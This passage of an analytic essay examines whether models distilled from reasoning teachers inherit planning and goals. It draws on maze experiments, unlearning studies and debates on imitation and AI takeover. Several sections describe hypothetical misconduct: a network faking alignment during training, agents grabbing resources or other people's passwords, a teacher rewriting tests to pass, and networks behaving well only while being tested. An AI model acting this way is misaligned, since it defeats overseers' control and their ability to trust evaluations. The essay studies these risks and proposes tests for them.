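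There is some evidence that students learn the style of a trace before its reasoning. Li, Yue and colleagues found that the tokens whose ranking changed most after training on long traces or a large teacher's outputs were mostly stylistic words such as "wait", "but" and "let". In the deletion experiment by Li, Cao and colleagues, a student trained on traces with two thirds of the steps missing used reflective phrases 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but was no more accurate. That student was large, though, so poor data as well as limited capacity can lead a student to copy the style without the reasoning.

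*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes two possible reasons why small reasoning models fail. They might not recognize and abandon an unproductive line of reasoning, or the problem might require information that they can't recover by reasoning, however long they continue. The mathematics specialist's better results fit the second explanation. Neither explanation requires the student to have found a shortcut.

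In a larger study, *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between student and teacher directly. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on web text, then measured each student's loss on real text. The students learned to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for each token, which gave them more information than the teacher's words alone.

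As the teacher improved, the student improved at first but eventually got worse, a pattern known as the capacity gap. The KL divergence between teacher and student grew as the teacher improved in every case tested. In the terms of premise 2, the shortfall D was larger for a stronger generator, so a student of fixed size got further from any threshold that might require it to compute as its teacher did.

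*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that a student's size determines the best size for its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues later found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own loss. They describe the gap between teacher and student as a gap in learning capacity, which covers both the functions a network can represent and how well training can find them. These two factors correspond to premises 3 and 4, and the scaling laws don't separate them.

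They also found that distillation can't achieve a lower loss than ordinary training if both have enough data or computing power. So for web text, a teacher makes learning more efficient but doesn't lower the loss the student can eventually reach. R1's traces may be different, because they contain ways of working on a problem that rarely appear in human writing.

These studies support the prediction that students fall short of much stronger teachers. Whether small students compensate with shortcuts is still untested, because students that attempted the right procedure but made more mistakes could also have lower accuracy and a higher loss.

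### Problems unlike the training data

A* works on any maze and runs longer on harder ones. Valmeekam and colleagues used this to test whether their networks had learned the algorithm. They trained a network on 50,000 mazes whose correct search logs were between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens long, then tested it on easier and harder ones.

| Length of the correct log | Mazes solved | Valid logs among solved mazes |
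|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

A constant risk of error per token wouldn't explain such a steep drop. A risk that gave 67.8% accuracy on logs of about 2,250 tokens, the middle of the training range, would give about 48% at 4,250 tokens. The network therefore seems to have learned something less general than A*. Part of the problem may be that transformers often perform badly at positions in a text they never reached in training, even if they have learned the right rule for each step.

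Changing the type of maze avoids some of that difficulty. The network trained on half a million loop-free mazes solved 83.2% of loop-free mazes from a different generator and 54.0% of loop-free mazes with long corridors. It solved none of the cave-like mazes, which have open chambers and loops. The version trained on mismatched logs solved 11.7% of the caves. After reinforcement learning on loop-free mazes, the first network solved 89.6% of mazes of that kind but still none of the caves.

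The length of the network's logs shows the same limit. On familiar mazes, the logs almost always got longer when A* needed more operations, but on mazes with randomly placed walls, their length had practically no relation to difficulty. On competition mathematics, R1 writes fewer than 7,000 tokens for simple problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. But the maze result shows that a network can learn to write more on harder problems of one kind without being able to judge difficulty in general.

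Tests of distilled language models can rarely change the conditions this cleanly, because the models' makers can't list everything the original model was trained on. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the teacher scored 75% on the 2025 AIME, close to its 79.8% on the 2024 exam, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation for R1's success. This result doesn't show how R1's students would do on a very different kind of problem.

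Li, Cao and colleagues found that the model trained on 17,000 of R1's traces improved greatly at competition mathematics, but its score on grade-school problems in several languages fell from 42.3% to 33.7%. A general improvement in reasoning should have helped with these easy problems. However, the model may have understood them and answered in the wrong language or format, so the drop doesn't prove that it had learned only to imitate.

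Strictly speaking, only the maze experiments support the prediction that failures will show whether a model is reasoning or mimicking, because there researchers know both the teacher's procedure and all the training data. For a fair comparison in language models, researchers would train one copy of a base model on traces and another by reinforcement learning until they scored equally on familiar problems, then test both on problems that need new steps. The comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* isn't a fair test of this kind because its two models had very different scores to begin with.

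### Abilities that don't appear in the output

Since the loss depends only on outputs, it doesn't train a student to do a computation that never affects the teacher's outputs on the training text. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with abilities that a teacher had but didn't use.

Researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another with the same architecture on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages. They trained a second student in the same way, starting from random parameters. Both students' KL divergence from the English-only model fell almost to zero.

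The two students now behaved almost identically but differed internally. When the researchers trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual student recovered the language quickly, while the student that had started from random parameters learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The same thing happened with models that could add and subtract, where the hidden ability was multiplication and division.

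This is direct evidence that near-perfect prediction doesn't determine what a network contains. One student kept an ability that its teacher lacked and that no longer showed in its own outputs. Premise 2 could still be true of abilities that the outputs depend on, since a student can't match a teacher's English without some way of predicting English. But the premise doesn't rule out leftover abilities that the outputs don't depend on.

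In the reverse experiment, Lee and colleagues used standard "unlearning" methods to suppress Korean in a bilingual model, which hid the ability without removing it. They trained a new student from random parameters on this model's outputs, and the student learned its English. When both were then trained on Korean, the student learned it much more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen the language. The hidden ability didn't pass to the student because it no longer affected the teacher's outputs.

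If the same is true of planning, a student will inherit a teacher's planning only to the extent that it affects what the teacher writes, such as the next step in a trace. A plan that would become active only in situations missing from the data gives the student nothing to predict. The result may not carry over fully to a large reasoning model, because the models tested had about 100 million parameters and the speed of relearning is an indirect measure of a hidden ability.

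The argument also depends on the student starting from random parameters. DeepSeek's students began as pretrained models, and fine-tuning them on traces wouldn't necessarily remove the abilities they already had. If someone finds a planner in such a student, it could have come from the teacher's traces, the original pretraining, or both. Examining the student before and after distillation would help to tell these apart.

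## From containing a planner to having goals

Suppose all four premises hold for some network, so it compares options by their expected results when it predicts a planner. Whether the network has goals is still an open question. For example, a network trained on records of chess games predicts both White's and Black's moves. If it looks ahead, it has to do so for both players, and it can't be trying to make both of them win.

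### Modelled, enacted and own goals

A network that predicts the route-finder might model a goal without having it. It reads the start and the destination, a routine inside it compares routes, and it gives the best first turn a high probability. The destination is just one of the routine's inputs and changes with every trip.

The same network can also enact a goal. If someone connects it to a taxi that takes whichever turn the network rates most likely, the taxi will head for the destination. The network's parameters haven't changed, but its outputs now move the taxi, and the network receives the new position before choosing the next turn. If the network handles closed roads well, the taxi will keep heading for the destination after a detour.

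Or the network might have a goal of its own, which stays the same whichever planner it is predicting. The usual candidate is accurate prediction, because that is what training rewards. If a network with this goal controlled the taxi, it might never reach the destination because it keeps to streets where the next turn is easy to predict.

An enacted goal can do harm even if the network has no goal of its own. A lookup table could also drive the taxi to its destination, although the table doesn't choose turns because of where they lead.

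### Learning a planner without its limits

David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that copying a planner could produce a more dangerous planner. If a flexible model favours simple explanations and learns to imitate human decisions, it should end up approximating the process behind them, which includes planning. It probably won't learn that process exactly, so it might plan towards something people don't want, and adopt instrumental goals, such as gaining money or access, because they help with almost any aim. In Krueger's example, a person plans over a limited period, but the AI learns to plan without that limit.

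Suppose an office worker can write one report a day, or first spend 30 days acquiring staff and equipment that would raise her output to three a day. Over H days, she writes H reports if she starts at once and 3(H − 30) if she acquires the resources first. The second is larger only when H is above 45. A planner who looks 20 days ahead never acquires the resources, while one who looks ahead without limit always does. The two planners behave identically on jobs that offer no such opportunity, so training a network on records of those jobs doesn't determine which planner it copies.

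*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) reconstructs Krueger's argument as one about simplicity. "Accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would", so a learner biased toward simple explanations might learn the first. Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to explain all of its data, and no human has ever planned without limit. People spend hours on the wording of a paper, but they don't take over the world to make sure it gets published. The hypothesis that people plan optimally in a few special situations and like humans everywhere else is more complicated than the hypothesis that they always plan like humans.

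Suppose, for illustration, that the unlimited planner takes 10 fewer bits to describe than the limited one, and that the probability of the worker passing up the extra staff is 0.5 under the limited planner and 0.01 under the unlimited one. Each time the worker passes up the staff, the unlimited explanation loses 5.6 bits relative to the limited one, so two such observations cancel its advantage. This reply is strong where the data come from people, because human records contain many missed chances to gain money or power.

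Krueger later suggested that a neural network might learn in sudden insights, discovering how to plan before it discovers the limits of human planning. The period in between would be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter, though, expect an advanced learner to find any small change that explains the data better. Training can miss an available improvement, as it did with the star-graph networks, but a partial solution didn't help there. Even a rough idea of people's limits should improve predictions of what they do. Also, nobody carries out a network's outputs while it trains on fixed records, so the dangerous period matters mainly if developers deploy the network too early.

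Krueger acknowledges in the post that small mistakes in imitation may be harmless and that designers could choose models that are unlikely to learn planning, and ends by saying that the significance of the problem is very uncertain.

### A plan that nobody carries out

Cohen and Hutter also answer an argument they attribute to Yudkowsky. In a tweet from January 2023, he wrote that anything able to simulate a human doing means-end reasoning must have the ability to do such reasoning somewhere inside it. Their reconstruction adds a second step, in which the reasoning routine finds that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends and then controls them. The tweet they quote makes only the first claim, which is close to premise 2.

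Their main reply is that a planning routine has to be given a goal, a set of available actions, and a model of what those actions do. Suppose the imitator is predicting someone who wants to manufacture computers and can send emails and use a bank account. The routine works out which emails to send and which payments to make. But it only writes values into a computer's memory, so no computers get made unless something else sends the emails and makes the payments. The routine could act on the world directly if its inputs described writing those values as its available actions and modelled their real effects. Predicting a person doesn't require such inputs, because people don't act by writing values into that memory.

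Cohen and Hutter add that "means-end reasoning" covers two very different kinds of planning. People plan fairly well but a bit lazily, and an imitator has to reproduce that kind. The other kind uses every resource the planner could possibly reach, and they see no reason why predicting events on Earth would require simulating such a planner.

The reply about inputs works for a modelled goal, since it shows that a network can contain a planner without the planner controlling the network. For an enacted goal, where something does send the emails, safety depends on how human-like the plans are. The paper's opening argument also depends on this. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so an AI that took control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a person.

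One can object that nobody has ever been able to take such control, so the data don't show what people would do with that ability. Some would probably use it. But an imitator that acquired it would already be doing something no human has done, and it's unclear how imitation alone would lead to that. The objection is stronger for a system that runs thousands of copies at high speed, since each copy could behave like an ordinary person while together they had far more power than one person.

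### When the teacher is a strong optimizer

Cohen and Hutter defend only the imitation of humans. They consider long-term planning agents trained by reinforcement learning a serious danger, because developers train them to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible. Distillation can combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to train an AI agent to finish long computing tasks by any effective means. They record its reasoning and commands, train a student model to predict those records, and then connect the student to a program that runs each command it writes.

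Neither reply applies here. The program runs the commands, so a plan the student writes gets carried out. The plans don't have to resemble a lazy human's, because the teacher isn't human.

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) states the general result for behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to predict a demonstrator's actions. Write h for everything the system has observed so far and a for its next action. If some setting of the student can reproduce the teacher exactly, and training reaches the lowest possible expected loss, then

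π_student(a | h) = π_teacher(a | h)

for practically every history h that the teacher's own behaviour produces. So if the teacher looks for other people's passwords when it runs short of computing power, a perfect student does too. A well-behaved teacher would pass on its good behaviour in the same way.

Part of the reply to Krueger is also weaker when a developer distils a strong agent. Cohen and Hutter doubt that anyone could assemble a dataset made up entirely of optimally planned actions, since people can't recognize them. But the developer only has to record what the agent does. Krueger's post already treats imitation of humans as just one example, and raises the same problem for any generator that seems to plan over a long horizon. If the agent rarely passes up a useful resource, the records contain little evidence against unlimited planning.

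The danger comes from training on optimizers whose actions include things like acquiring money or computers. The transformers trained on Stockfish learned from an extremely strong optimizer, but it could choose only among legal chess moves, so its records contain no examples of such actions.

An imperfect student may also pursue the goal less reliably than its teacher. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, describes how a small error, such as a misaligned grasp, can lead a robot into situations that its training data never covered. The equation above does not apply to those situations. A student could pursue the teacher's goal while events go as they did in the records, then struggle after an unfamiliar error message. Developers can reduce this problem by having the expert supply the right action in situations that the student reaches. DeepSeek did something similar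 by training a student on the student's own outputs. This makes the student more useful, but it would also make a bad enacted goal more persistent.

### Could a predictor want to be accurate?

Copying a strong optimizer doesn't by itself give the student a goal that it keeps when it predicts someone else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a goal to grow out of the parts of a predictor that direct its attention. Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument in 2008, and Cohen and Hutter lay it out in steps. In their version, very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to think about, and those decisions serve the goal of accuracy. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources, and the part that directs attention will notice this and try to get control.

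They point out that accuracy is a short-term goal, since nothing that happens after the prediction matters to it. But their main reply is that this part of the network might have no reason to believe its choices could affect the Earth before the computation ends, even if it knows a lot about the Earth because this helps to predict people. Its choices have only ever affected which computations run next, and a model in which the effects end there explains everything this part has experienced. A model in which its choices also change the outside world needs an extra connection that this part has never observed.

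This reply fits ordinary next-token training, in which the network never gets to make a prediction come true.

That argument is less convincing for a student that trains on its own outputs, because what it writes determines what it must predict next. If the training method counts later penalties against earlier tokens, the student could lower its loss by steering towards text on which it easily matches its teacher. This would be a real incentive to steer, but only within a transcript. With tools, the steering could extend beyond the transcript, because a command can change the files that the student reads next.

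A network might instead acquire a goal unrelated to prediction. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019 and called it deceptive alignment, and Cohen and Hutter adapt their argument to imitation. In this scenario, an agent inside the network understands that training changes its parameters whenever it predicts badly. It therefore predicts well during training to protect its goal, then pursues that goal after deployment.

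Cohen and Hutter doubt that the agent would acquire the beliefs this requires, such as the belief that its world continues after the next parameter update. They also doubt that it could protect itself. The network must contain some part that works out what a human would do, and during training the agent only has to approve that part's answer, which takes no intelligence. Further training should therefore replace the agent with something simpler, or put its parameters to better use.

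The bilingual student that kept traces of its Korean gives some reason for caution, since it shows that training doesn't always remove what a network no longer needs. But unused Korean is very different from an agent that protects its goal. Cohen and Hutter also say that their argument gets more complicated for networks that use the same parameters more than once, as looped transformers do.

### Imitation against reinforcement learning

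Steven Byrnes thinks imitation is the reason language models have behaved fairly well. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he points out that training turns an observation directly into behaviour. When the next letter in the training text is "a", the network becomes more likely to output "a". A person, however, can predict what a rival will say and feel no urge to say it. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky misses this difference when he compares a language model to an actress, who has her own motives behind the performance.

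On this view, the network's predictions are also its actions. Kind behaviour in human text is rarely the first step in a ruthless scheme, so a model that copies the text will usually stay kind when the situation changes.

Byrnes thinks most of a language model's ability comes from this stage too. He illustrates this with made-up probabilities that a model would write a difficult proof. The probability is 10⁻⁵⁰ for an untrained network. Training on text raises it to 0.1%, human or AI feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to 30%. Training on text therefore accounts for about 156 of the 164 bits of improvement, and the later stages account for 8.

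Even if these numbers were right, they wouldn't show that the model's aims come mostly from prediction. Eight bits are enough to pick one pattern of behaviour out of 256. If a small share of what the model learned from text is cheating, and cheating earns rewards, a little reinforcement learning could make it common. *Foom & Doom 2* raises much the same worry. It describes early training environments where models could succeed by lying and cheating, and cites user reports that reasoning models did both more than earlier models. Byrnes expects that developers can reduce the lying and cheating that reinforcement learning causes, but he doesn't know whether they can eliminate it.

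*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) argues that, in practice, an AI can accomplish impressive things only by imitating skilled humans or by searching for actions that bring about the outcomes it wants. The paper calls the second method consequentialism and argues that it is ruthless by default. It also argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have to go far beyond human data, which only consequentialism makes possible. So either language models remain mostly imitators and some other kind of AI becomes superintelligent, or developers turn language models into consequentialists. The paper predicts ruthlessness in both cases unless somebody finds a new way to prevent it.

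Commenters on the essay questioned whether these are the only possibilities. They argued that humans invented writing and science, so a sufficiently good imitation of humans ought to invent things too, and might do so with human social instincts. Byrnes replied by imagining millions of language models running in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make the kind of progress human civilization has made, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks this selection has to depend on results, and that over centuries it would outweigh whatever the models had learned from human text.

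This shows that the influence of imitation could fade, but not that whatever replaces it must be ruthless, since humans also selected ideas by their results. One commenter noted that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so studies that found it added little may already be out of date.

Distillation makes the contrast between prediction and reinforcement learning less clear. A student trained only to predict the outputs of a teacher shaped by reinforcement learning imitates whatever that training produced. On Byrnes's account, the favourable mix of behaviour comes from human text, not from prediction itself. Training the student on an agent's records instead could lose that benefit, even if the student never receives a reward.

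Many developers try to keep some of the benefit by penalizing a model during reinforcement learning for moving away from its original predictions. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue that this doesn't reliably control an advanced agent when the original model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person. The penalty is a KL divergence, so an action to which the predictor gives a probability of 1% adds at most 6.6 bits to the penalty, even if the agent takes it every time. A predictor that is unsure what the trusted person would do in a strange situation might easily give a harmful action that much probability. So an imitator can be safe to run by itself, but penalizing another agent for departing from its predictions may not make that agent safe.

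### Goals that depend on context

Instead of simply having or lacking a goal, the student might pursue one in some situations and ignore it in others. Jeremy Gillen and mattmacdermott disagree in *Context-dependent consequentialism* about how stable this arrangement would be. They imagine an AI that can complete a six-month machine learning research project, which requires it to set objectives, make plans and revise them. They consider whether the AI would also break into a server to get more processors.

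mattmacdermott thinks it might not. An AI trained on human data could learn to combine human-like tactics in new ways, and breaking into servers might never come up as an option. It could know perfectly well how to do so, because what a system knows and what it plans with are different things. It might search ahead when it plays chess but simply repeat jokes it has heard. He expects more capable systems to rely more on learned habits, as amortized optimizers do, and not necessarily on more search.

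Gillen replies that research constantly requires noticing what you lack and finding a way to get it, so an AI that does this in thousands of situations should also do it when it lacks processors. He claims that any truly new six-month project has more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than taking the processors would. mattmacdermott had no immediate answer.

Later in the dialogue, mattmacdermott points out that some language models can name Tom Cruise's mother but can't name her son when given only her name. The knowledge a model can use evidently depends on how a question comes up. Gillen expects general strategies for finding missing information to overcome such gaps. He also argues that an AI stuck on a problem for months would notice that it had never considered certain kinds of ideas and try to correct this.

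The maze networks that solved most mazes of one kind and none of another are some evidence for mattmacdermott's view, since their skill didn't carry over even though the task was the same. But they were small and narrowly trained, and Gillen's argument concerns systems able to do original research. If he's right, limits that come only from what the data happened to contain will weaken as students become more capable. A student of an agent that already takes whatever resources it needs might lack those limits from the start.

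### What would separate the cases

Looking inside a network can show that it plans, but it can't distinguish a goal the network models from one it enacts, because the network may be identical in both cases. Telling them apart requires carrying out the network's outputs and seeing what happens when they meet obstacles. Gillen adds that the obstacles must be new and varied, and that the tester must know the training history well enough to rule out remembered solutions.

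Suppose a student is trained on the records of a teacher that learned to pass programming tests by rewriting the tests. Researchers could lock the test files and watch what the student does. If it keeps trying to edit them, or gives up, it has probably just copied the teacher's step. If it finds a way to cheat that isn't in the records, and finds another when researchers block that one, its outputs are directed at a passing score. If it writes a correct program instead, researchers would need to try tests that can't be passed honestly in order to learn more.

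If the network has a goal of its own, it should keep that goal when it predicts a different planner. Researchers could have the network play the buyer in some negotiations and the seller in others. If it only adopts the goal of whoever it is predicting, it should bargain well for both. If it shifts both sides towards the same outcome, against what each of them wants, it may have its own goal, though a bias in the data could have the same effect. To test whether the taxi network aims to predict accurately, researchers could offer it a choice between the route to the destination and a loop where every turn is easy to predict. If it repeatedly chose the loop on maps where no training route did anything similar, that would be evidence of this aim.

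A network that recognized these tests could behave well until they were over, so researchers would also want evidence from inside it. In the rhyming experiments, changing an internal signal changed the word that a model was writing towards. If changing the signal for a destination redirected the taxi, even around new obstacles, the network would be planning for whatever goal that signal represented. To show that the network had a goal of its own, researchers would need a different finding, such as a signal that stays active whoever the network is predicting and affects its choices in every case.

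mattmacdermott suggests a simpler experiment that could start with existing models. Researchers would train a model to carry out some complicated procedure, then train it to output only "blah" whenever "blah" appears in the prompt. By examining its internals, they could find out whether it had altered the procedure or added a separate rule that bypasses it. He is more than 80% confident that it would usually add the rule. Gillen came to agree for a single word, but he still expects a general problem-solving procedure to override many learned restrictions on longer tasks.
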